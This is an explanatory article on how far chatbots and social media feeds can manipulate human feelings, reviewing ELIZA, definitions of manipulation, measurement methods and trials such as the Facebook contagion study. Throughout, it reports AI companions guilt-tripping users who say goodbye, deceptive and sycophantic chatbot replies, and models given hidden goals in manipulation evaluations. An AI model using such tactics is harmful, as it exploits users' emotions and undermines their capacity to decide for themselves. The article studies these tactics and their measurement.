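# How susceptible human emotions and affections are to manipulation by AI systems

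## What it means for an AI system to manipulate a feeling

An AI system manipulates a person emotionally when it influences their feelings, or influences their beliefs or actions through those feelings, in a way that bypasses their capacity to reason. Most research on this covers chatbots, which converse in ordinary language, and social media feeds, which select what each user sees. Chatbots began with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s.

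*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a very simple program of the same name. It scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up by a rule attached to that keyword, and joined the pieces to a stock phrase. "I am very unhappy these days" could come back as "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" If it found no keyword, the program printed an empty remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's words into questions. Weizenbaum chose that setting because a therapist can seem to know nothing of the world without seeming stupid. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the question has a purpose, and this assumption protects what Weizenbaum called the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood".

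The story that made ELIZA famous comes from *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then asked him to leave the room. In a 1976 book, which *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes at length, he recalled being startled at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR.

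People often read too much into this story. Someone typing personal things in front of an employer may want privacy out of embarrassment, with no feeling for the program. New users were also told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role, so some of the emotion Weizenbaum saw may have been acting. Berry and Ciston found several versions of the famous published dialogue with an unhappy young woman, which suggests that somebody tidied it for print. They wondered whether the women in these stories were composites, though they later wrote that they were nearly certain of the secretary's name. The stories still support the modest conclusion that a person can confide in a program while knowing perfectly well that it is one.

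Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass built a theory on that sort of observation in the 1990s. They held that people treat computers as social actors, automatically applying the manners and expectations they apply to one another, even while denying that a machine deserves them. They argued from evolution that the brain never developed a separate response for machines, because for nearly all of human history only living creatures gave praise or showed other rich social behaviour.

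In a 1994 experiment on politeness, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the tutor on that same machine, and ten on an identical one in another room. The first group gave it 5.6 out of 10 and the second 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to the computer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar attributes the change to novelty, because a computer with any social behaviour was strange in 1994 and is ordinary now, and thinks the response to today's chatbots may also fade within a generation.

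The failed replication weakens the claim that the response is automatic and universal. It bears less directly on chatbots, because both experiments removed social cues from the computer, which had no face or voice, never used the word "I" and expressed no emotion. Heyselaar also acknowledges that participants may have been polite in both rooms because they assumed the two machines shared their answers. Other evidence is mixed. In *One size fits all?*, a study of human behaviour towards robots, participants showed robots less consideration than people show each other. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) warns, however, that single sessions with fixed-rule computers are a poor guide to chatbots that keep a history of their user and adapt to it, so people's responses to those chatbots need to be tested directly.

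### Emotion, mood and affection

"Feeling" covers states that differ in how long they last and what they are about. An emotion is a short response to something in particular, such as a stab of guilt at a reproach. A mood is how good or bad, calm or excited, a person feels at the time, and it need not be about anything. Affection is warmth towards someone in particular that lasts between meetings and through bad moods. It can deepen into attachment, a lasting bond whose signs are seeking contact and distress at separation. A person who typed to ELIZA's DOCTOR script for ten minutes may have felt relief and gone home more cheerful without developing any affection for the program.

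These states also give different opportunities to anyone who wants to influence a person. An emotion can sway a single decision if it arises at the right moment, though the direction depends on the emotion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, cites research in which guilt made people more willing to agree, while anger sometimes made them argue back. A mood isn't directed at anything in particular and may affect many small judgements over an afternoon. Affection works more slowly but gives repeated chances to influence someone, since people are more inclined to grant requests from someone they like. Evidence that a feed has shifted somebody's mood therefore doesn't show that a chatbot can make that person fond of it.

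### Persuasion and its neighbours

Suppose a user is about to cancel their subscription to a companion app, a chatbot product sold as a friend or confidant. The company could explain what the subscription costs and what the user has got from it. El-Sayed and colleagues call this rational persuasion, which is influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The company could deceive the user, deliberately planting a false belief, by falsely claiming that the chatbot's memories of them will vanish at midnight. It could coerce the user by blocking access to their bank account until they pay, which constrains their options until only one is reasonable. It could nudge the user by making renewal the default, which changes how the choice is laid out but leaves every option in place. Or it could send a message that makes the user ashamed of leaving, which is manipulation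 even if everything in the message is true.

In the DeepMind scheme, persuasion covers any influence on belief or action that a person could in principle resist. Manipulation is one kind of persuasion, and deception is a special case of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues count a chatbot's output as manipulative if it (1) is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users do, believe or prefer, (2) does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and (3) is likely to degrade the user's decision-making. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) keep this scheme in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* and summarize manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

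Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. The person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it, which is why people who find out afterwards feel played. They don't consider a nudge such as a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people think. But they find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts the healthy food at eye level, because that works outside awareness.

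Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle points out that people call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues answer that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. This answer is strained, because a person can see exactly what a guilt trip is for and still give in to it. Noggle sorts the rival theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each covers cases that the others miss. The DeepMind scheme covers open emotional tactics by borrowing the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason by working below awareness and influence that counters reason by stirring a feeling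 that the person notices and that pulls against their own judgement.

An appeal to emotion need not be manipulative. Fear of a real danger helps a person act sensibly, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotional information belongs in good reasoning. In 1996, Noggle proposed a test for separating fair appeals from unfair ones, under which an emotion falls short of its ideal when it is inappropriate to the situation. Grief is appropriate to a death, for example, but guilt over closing an app is appropriate only if closing it wrongs someone.

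### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy, or to the soundness of their thinking, from the way the influence works. Outcome harm is damage that results from what the person then believes or does. Honest persuasion can lead to outcome harm, as when good arguments for a healthier diet lead somebody into an eating disorder. Manipulation can also have a good outcome. If a chatbot frightened a smoker into quitting with invented statistics, it would improve the smoker's health but still undermine their autonomy.

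Regulation and research differ in how much they focus on the manipulative process and how much on its effects. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Their own study measures both how often a model produces manipulative cues (propensity) and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change (efficacy). They found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. El-Sayed and colleagues give a practical reason for examining the process. Advice to count calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight, and a developer often cannot know which user is asking. The developer can still check the message for fearmongering or false claims.

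In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulation reduced someone's autonomy has to show it empirically. Noggle discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and begins to waver. A friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution supports her own considered choice, but an honest way of doing this would still have been better. That preference for honesty is a good reason to believe in process harm, though the example also suggests that the harm can be small compared with what is at stake.

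### Films, comfort and feigned sadness

A film director who lingers on a dying dog and brings in the strings uses non-rational means to produce grief in people who have lost nothing. Few viewers could say how the editing worked on them. Noggle holds that the ordinary presumption against manipulation does not apply to drama, which makes sense because the audience came to be moved. The DeepMind definition leads to the same verdict for a different reason, which is that the film need not cause anyone to decide anything badly. The verdict would change for a film that used staged footage to raise money.

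Comforting a grieving user is harder to classify as manipulation or not, because sympathy offers no evidence and its purpose is to change how someone feels. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) consider a similar case, in which a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and have no one to talk to. A chatbot with a hidden aim of increasing dependence may present itself as the only place to turn, while one with a prosocial aim may give support that leaves the user freer to turn elsewhere. Both could sound equally warm. Shen and colleagues treat whether an influence is manipulative and whether it is wrong as separate questions, so on their account an influence with a kind but hidden aim may still be manipulative.

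El-Sayed and colleagues also write that AI systems are incapable of emotions or bonds, so their displays of closeness always risk deceiving people. It seems too strict to condemn all comfort from AI for this reason. Telling a widower that grief has no timetable can console him whether or not he thinks the chatbot feels anything, whereas "I miss her too" can console him only if he believes the chatbot misses her.

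When a user says goodnight and a chatbot replies that it will be sad and alone, the aim is obvious, so we can object without a theory of covert influence. The message pressures the user to stay by attaching guilt to leaving, and if the program has no feelings, it is also deceptive because the guilt is unwarranted. El-Sayed and colleagues list expressions of emotional dependence on the user among the features that can make a chatbot persuasive. They also state flatly that AI systems have no mental states, a philosophical position that others dispute. The dispute matters little in this case, because a guilt trip is still pressure when it comes from a person whose feelings are real.

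### Manipulation that nobody intended

A chatbot can produce such a message without any designer having planned it, because of how chatbots are trained. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, much of it written by people. That text includes love letters, sales pitches and guilt trips, and the model becomes able to continue any of them. People then compare alternative answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind, usually with the help of a second model that predicts the ratings. If people give higher marks to replies that flatter them, this training strengthens flattery, whether or not anyone wanted it. El-Sayed and colleagues mention this as a route to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A company that trained its chatbot on how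 long users stay could similarly end up with one that pleads with them not to go.

Whether to call that manipulation depends on how much intention matters. Susser and colleagues require it, and Akbulut and colleagues use the word "deliberately", though their count of manipulative cues doesn't depend on intention. El-Sayed and colleagues consider only what an output is likely to do. Noggle describes several ways to handle software that settles on manipulative tactics by trial and error: one can drop the requirement, deny that the software manipulates, or say that it does so in a looser sense. In Klenk's account, a manipulator is instead indifferent to whether the method reveals any reasons to the target. This account suits the question of blame, since a company can be careless about why its users keep returning. Intention hardly matters when asking how susceptible people are, because a user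 who stays up another hour out of guilt loses that hour whether or not anyone intended it.

How easily human feelings can be steered also matters to two claims about the future of AI, because both rely on what people write, like and reward. The first is that AI will come to hold human values because it learns from human data. The second is that people can raise an AI to share those values, much as they raise a child.

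## How susceptibility is measured

Susceptibility is how much a person's feelings or choices change because of an attempt to influence them. If a chatbot pleads with a user not to log off, the user's susceptibility on that occasion is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is how sad they feel after the plea and Y(0) is how sad they would have felt without it. Nobody can observe both quantities, because the user either got the plea or didn't, and a user who feels sad afterwards may have been sad already.

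Randomised trials deal with this problem by comparing groups. Researchers randomly assign people to the influence or a control condition, so the two groups should start out similar on average in mood, loneliness, fondness for chatbots and everything else. The difference between the group averages then estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0), but it doesn't show whose feelings changed. A difference of two points could mean that everyone's score changed by two points, or that one person in twenty changed by forty and the rest didn't change.

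### What the control group does

A trial's result depends on what the control group does. If the trial tests a warm, chatty companion, comparing its users with people who have no chatbot measures the effect of having one at all. Comparing them with users of a blunter chatbot measures the effect of the warmth, which could be zero even if both chatbots cheer people up.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, by text or by voice and on different kinds of topic. Average loneliness fell slightly, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall. The trial can compare voice with text, but it can't show whether a lonely person is better off with ChatGPT than without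 it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial of relationship-seeking behaviour, mainly compares chatbots adjusted to seek a bond with chatbots adjusted to avoid one. These may differ more than a warm chatbot differs from an ordinary one.

Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards to turn over that favoured one side of a question, while other participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to argue for one side. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading material. In the health experiments, where people chose between two invented food supplements, the cards were reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. People who talked to a model with a hidden goal, but no instruction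 to use manipulative tactics, were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The model may still have influenced them, since the same conversations might have looked effective against a control group that read nothing.

Some studies expose the control group to the full manipulative influence too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tests software that warns users about manipulative patterns in a chat, and its control group faced those patterns with no warning. Comparing the groups measures how much the warning protects people, but doesn't show how susceptible they are without it.

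### Questionnaires

The most direct way to measure a feeling is to ask about it. Kirk and colleagues had people mark their mood before and after emotional conversations on a grid with one axis for how pleasant they felt and another for how aroused. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a set of experiments on how chatbots respond to a goodbye, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) asked people to rate on a 100-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I felt angry". But such ratings depend on memory and candour. Participants in the farewell experiment rated how they had felt when the chatbot first answered their goodbye, but they did so only after the whole chat was over, and some had talked to it for several more minutes by then.

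Loneliness scales cover a longer period. Fang and colleagues used the ULS-8, an eight-item questionnaire with statements such as "I lack companionship", which they scored from 1 to 4. They measured contact with other people separately, because someone can feel lonely in a crowded house. Loneliness changes slowly, so a four-week trial may miss an effect that takes a year to build up. In their trial, a participant who began one point lonelier than another ended the month about 0.88 points lonelier, so most of the variation at the end was already present at the start.

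Scales of emotional dependence on AI are newer, and it is less clear what they measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, discusses the item "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots", which is close to the ordinary meaning of dependence. But a scale in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) also includes "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". Someone whom a chatbot had comforted would agree with that, so benefiting from the chatbot would raise their dependence score. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) uses the AI Attachment Scale, which includes the item "I try to treat AI respectfully", so being polite to AI raises a person's attachment score.

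Kirk and colleagues avoided some of this confusion by using a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", as their main measure of attachment. They used it to gauge separation distress and also tracked three other markers of attachment: feeling understood by the chatbot, relying on it and confiding in it. With only one item, though, a person who misreads it or answers carelessly has no other answers to balance the mistake.

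### Words, bodies and behaviour

Researchers who study social media often can't question millions of users, so they estimate mood by counting emotional words in posts, such as "happy" or "awful", from a fixed list. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, point out that this works only if people's word choices reflect how they feel, and give reasons to doubt that they do. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared word counts with a separate measure of emotion for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. Even at 0.2, one measure accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. People write posts for an audience, and may post about an enjoyable holiday during a week when they are mostly unhappy. A change in word counts is therefore weak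 evidence that people's feelings changed.

Bodily signals don't depend on what people choose to say. Skin conductance, for example, rises when a person sweats slightly. In *Autonomic arousal to emojis*, it rose as 100 healthy people looked at emotional pairings of emojis and words, particularly when the two clashed, which may reflect mental effort as well as feeling. It is harder to tell which emotion a signal reflects. According to *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, fear, anxiety and anger all activate the branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for action, while relief, contentment and sadness go mainly with the branch that calms it. A user who was relieved to leave a chatbot and one who was sad to leave it might therefore produce similar readings.

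*Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* treats the idea that every emotion has its own bodily "fingerprint" as a disputed hypothesis. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* explains that the two branches of the autonomic nervous system can act independently, so a researcher can't measure one and infer the state of the other. Bodily signals are best used alongside a question about what the person felt.

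Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating because it takes time, effort or money. De Freitas and colleagues counted how many seconds people stayed after saying goodbye and how many messages and words they sent. Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or spend a few unpaid minutes on a farewell. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to sign a petition or to give up part of a bonus of about three dollars. *AI Watchdog* measures a compliance rate, the share of steered decisions in which a person picked the option the scenario favoured, and separately records whether people noticed the manipulation.

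Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone why someone acted. When De Freitas and colleagues read 250 chats that continued after the user said goodbye, they found that 75% of the users had restated their wish to leave. A researcher who only counted messages would have classed these users as engaged. Someone may also say goodbye to a chatbot out of politeness, or pick the option an AI favours because they already preferred it. To interpret behaviour, researchers need to compare it with a control group's and, where possible, with what people report feeling.

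Combining different measures into one score makes results harder to interpret. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) built a "vulnerability index" from compliance, trust and emotional reaction and tested it on 120 people from mailing lists and online communities. Someone who calmly followed the chatbot's suggestion could get the same score as someone who was upset but refused. They also reported effects that lasted a week, but every participant saw both manipulative and neutral messages, so it is hard to tell which caused the lasting effects.

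### Propensity and efficacy

All these instruments measure people, so they assess efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, which depends only on what the model writes, as the share of a model's replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, such as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency. They used a second language model to count these replies, after checking its judgement against human ratings.

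In experiments on public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on policy.

A high propensity score doesn't prove that a model influenced anyone, and efficacy scores are also hard to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues asked for people's views on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation and counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint in the model's direction. Under this rule, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 10 to 45 doesn't. They call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed their mind in response to a fair argument, so a high score doesn't prove manipulation.

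Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, measure only propensity. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave 660 prompts to 14 models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Three of the 14 also judged all the replies, and found a "dark pattern" (a manipulative design technique) in 48% of cases on average. The prompts were deliberately provocative, so this isn't the rate in everyday use. The average also mixes emotional tactics, such as feigning friendship to retain a user, with other faults, such as favouring the developer's own products.

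More basically, no one read the replies as a user. A chatbot's declaration of friendship might charm one person and put off another, but *DarkBench* would score it the same either way. Simulated users don't fully solve this problem. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real participants. Benchmarks can show whether a model uses manipulative tactics, but not whether those tactics affect anyone. They remain useful because developers can run them cheaply before releasing a model and use them to compare models.

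### An invented trial

The same result can look trivial or alarming depending on how a researcher expresses it. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people use a companion app for a month. Half, chosen at random, get a version that pleads with users to stay, and the other half get one that simply says goodbye.

At the end, sadness at parting averages 42 out of 100 in the pleading group and 36 in the control group. Individual scores vary widely, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 30. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

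d = (42 − 36) / 30 = 0.2

Psychologists conventionally call this a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the pleading group has about a 56% chance of being sadder than a random person from the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. The two groups overlap almost entirely, so you couldn't tell from one person's score which version of the app they had used.

A trial with more participants can estimate such a difference more precisely. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point gap runs from about 2 to 10 points. With 50 in each group, it would run from about −6 to 18, and the trial couldn't rule out that the pleas made people less sad.

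The pleading group also sends an average of 2.0 further messages after saying goodbye, compared with 0.2 in the control group. This difference can accurately be described as a tenfold increase or as 1.8 extra messages, perhaps a minute of typing. Ratios can become very large when the control figure is close to zero, as it is when people have just said goodbye and the chatbot has accepted it. The "up to 14×" in the summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* is relative to a control average of 0.23 messages.

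Finally, 24% of the pleading group show some harmful pattern of use, compared with 20% of the control group. This is a relative increase of a fifth and an absolute increase of four percentage points. The number needed to harm is one divided by the absolute increase, or 1 / 0.04 = 25, so there is one extra case for every 25 people exposed. Most of the 24% would have shown the pattern anyway, so it would be wrong to say that the app harmed 24% of its users. The effect looks small in a laboratory, but if it held for a million users, there would be 40,000 extra cases. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which divides the odds in one group (24 to 76) by the odds in the other (20 to 80). The odds ratio here is 1.26, and readers who mistake it for a ratio of risks will slightly overestimate the effect.

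The seriousness of a number needed to harm depends on the harm being counted. Kirk and colleagues report a figure of 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots, defining harm as a pattern in people's ratings in which they miss the chatbot more while enjoying it less. The researchers did not diagnose anyone with an addiction.

### Faults that many of these studies share

People in experiments often guess what the researchers are looking for, and some change their responses to fit. Akbulut and colleagues used cover stories to prevent this, telling participants in the finance experiments that they were testing an investment platform. Disguising the purpose is harder in a trial that asks participants every Friday whether they feel sad that their chats are over. Random assignment removes the bias only if both groups guess equally well, and a gushing chatbot may make the purpose more obvious than a reserved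 one does.

Most participants are also paid. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and about nine in ten of those who began the chats stayed to the end. Outside a trial, someone who found the chatbot irritating would stop using it. Payment keeps such people in the data, which helps the statistics but makes it hard to tell how long anyone would have stayed by choice. The stakes are also usually low or imaginary. Participants in the finance experiments divided up a hypothetical $1,000, and a person may follow a chatbot's advice with pretend money but ignore it with their savings. Some of this gap is unavoidable because researchers can't ethically put participants' savings at risk.

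Findings about heavy users need particular care. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a type of chatbot but let people decide how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Participants averaged from about one minute a day to nearly 28. Those who talked longer were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot at the end, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Long conversations may have made them lonelier, but some may have become lonely first and then talked more. For example, adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't account for someone who turned to the chatbot after a breakup in the second week.

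Averages can also hide large effects on a few users. If a chatbot had no effect on 98 users in 100 and raised the distress of the other two by 50 points, the average would rise by one point, which most trials would not detect. Samples of the general public contain few people in a mental health crisis, and careful researchers often screen them out or monitor them. A reassuring average from such a sample is evidence about typical users, but it doesn't show how the same chatbot affects people who are already isolated or unwell.

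## Whether social media feeds can shift people's mood

To test whether social media feeds affect mood, researchers have altered people's feeds and paid people to leave a platform. A feed can provoke anger or sadness while someone is reading it, but its measured effects over days or weeks have been small or undetectable.

### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its main stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). An algorithm already chose which posts each person saw, because their friends wrote more than they could read. For the experiment, software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Some users saw fewer positive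 posts and others fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software left out each post of the targeted kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. Omitted posts remained visible on the friend's own page.

Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiment needed two control groups because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one, so hiding positive posts removed more of the feed. The researchers then counted the emotional words among the about 122 million words that users posted that week.

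Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect size (d) was 0.02, a tenth of what psychologists conventionally call small. Users wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the average person would have used one fewer positive word every five weeks. Those who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, a more noticeable change.

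Facebook hadn't asked any of these people whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and colleagues wrote that no researcher had read any posts and that everyone who opens an account agrees to Facebook's Data Use Policy, which they counted as informed consent. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, had decided that the project fell outside its ethics rules because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. That concern seems right, since someone who accepts a website's terms can't decline an experiment they have never heard of. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social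 Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) wrote that manipulating content on this scale has unknown consequences for the people involved, and they studied Twitter users by observation instead. Keeping the Facebook experiment secret did prevent participants from guessing its purpose and changing their behavior to match.

The experiment is good evidence that a feed can slightly change what people write, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they feel. Word counts track people's feelings only weakly, and people may match the tone of their friends' posts without sharing the feeling. Kramer and colleagues replied that scores from their word-counting software correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of wellbeing. They also argued that copying can't fully explain the results, because hiding negative posts made people use more positive words as well as fewer negative ones. This rules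 out simple copying of words, but someone whose feed is full of good news may also think it a bad time to complain. The evidence for these crossover effects is also the weakest in the paper. The paper reports a p-value below 0.003 for the rise in positive words, but the test statistic beside it (2.19) corresponds to about 0.03.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, asked people directly about their feelings. Their ten-day experiment, published in *Science* in November 2025, took place on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer before the 2024 US presidential election. The 1,256 participants agreed to install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A large language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards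 the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and classed it as hostile if it showed at least four.

The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days to provide a baseline. For the next week, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of one group of 727 people, and added hostile posts for half of another group of 529. The other halves kept their ordinary feeds as controls. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that users could not notice the re-ranking. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants told the researchers they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

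Occasionally, a short survey in the feed asked people to rate their emotions on sliders from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.05 points lower than their controls, and their sadness 3.68 points lower. People who saw more hostile posts rated their anger 5.13 points higher and their sadness 4.38 points higher, although the extension had added only about 11 posts a day on average. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. The day after the experiment, a survey asked how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media that week, and the groups did not differ significantly.

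The position of the sliders helps to explain this pattern. In the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the sliders appeared where the first hostile post would have been, while the controls saw them just after such a post. The five-point gap therefore mostly reflects people's emotional reaction to a post they had just read, and doesn't show that their mood changed for the rest of the day. The later survey asked people to recall their mood and gave them only five answer options, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. It did detect a change in attitudes. On a 100-point scale, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer towards the opposing party than their controls, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 points colder.

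*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looked for lasting effects in a longer trial of 9,386 people, including a control group, between September 2024 and February 2025. It used a browser extension to test five ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. For example, one promoted compassionate or curious posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from a range of credible sources. On average, the five rankings slightly reduced hostility between parties (by 0.027 standard deviations) but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups whose feeds gained news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have been unpleasant to read or may have displaced posts that people valued.

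Given this null result, such rankings are unlikely to have a large effect on wellbeing, though the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. The rankings were also meant to improve political attitudes or knowledge of the news, and a company that deliberately designed rankings to make people unhappy might have a larger effect.

### Paying people to leave

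Other trials have people stop using a platform instead of changing their feed. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report the two largest, both run before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups deactivated their accounts. Before and after, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

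Leaving Facebook improved a combined score of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step on a five-step scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%.

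Seven earlier trials had a weighted average effect of 0.11, but they were far smaller, and their individual estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47. Allcott and colleagues found a larger improvement, 0.111, among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. They had not planned that comparison, so the result needs a separate test.

These numbers don't measure the effect of going offline, because phone data from some participants show that about three-quarters of the time people saved on Facebook, and all the time they saved on Instagram, went to other apps. People who stayed off for the full six weeks also stood to earn $125 more than the controls, which may have improved some people's mood. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who would give up Facebook for $25 a week may differ from those who wouldn't.

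The small average effect is also not an upper limit on how far a feed could shift someone's mood. An ordinary feed mixes news of a friend's wedding with a stranger's insults, and their effects may largely cancel out over six weeks. Deliberately showing people only the insults would be closer to the experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues raised people's anger.

### How ranking favours emotional posts

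A feed can become angrier without anyone at the company intending it. The ranking system starts with records of which earlier posts people liked, replied to, shared or stopped to read. A model uses these records to predict how likely a user is to respond in each of these ways to each new post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's version predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

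Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001, or about 0.13. If the same user has a 4% chance of liking an infuriating political post and a 1% chance of replying to it, the post scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.01, or 0.31, and ranks above the photo. If the user then replies to say the post is wrong, that reply also counts in favour of showing them similar posts.

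Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that, as expected, the platform's algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. It is less certain that hostility itself attracts engagement. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased the time they spent on X by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking was probably not the best possible at holding attention.

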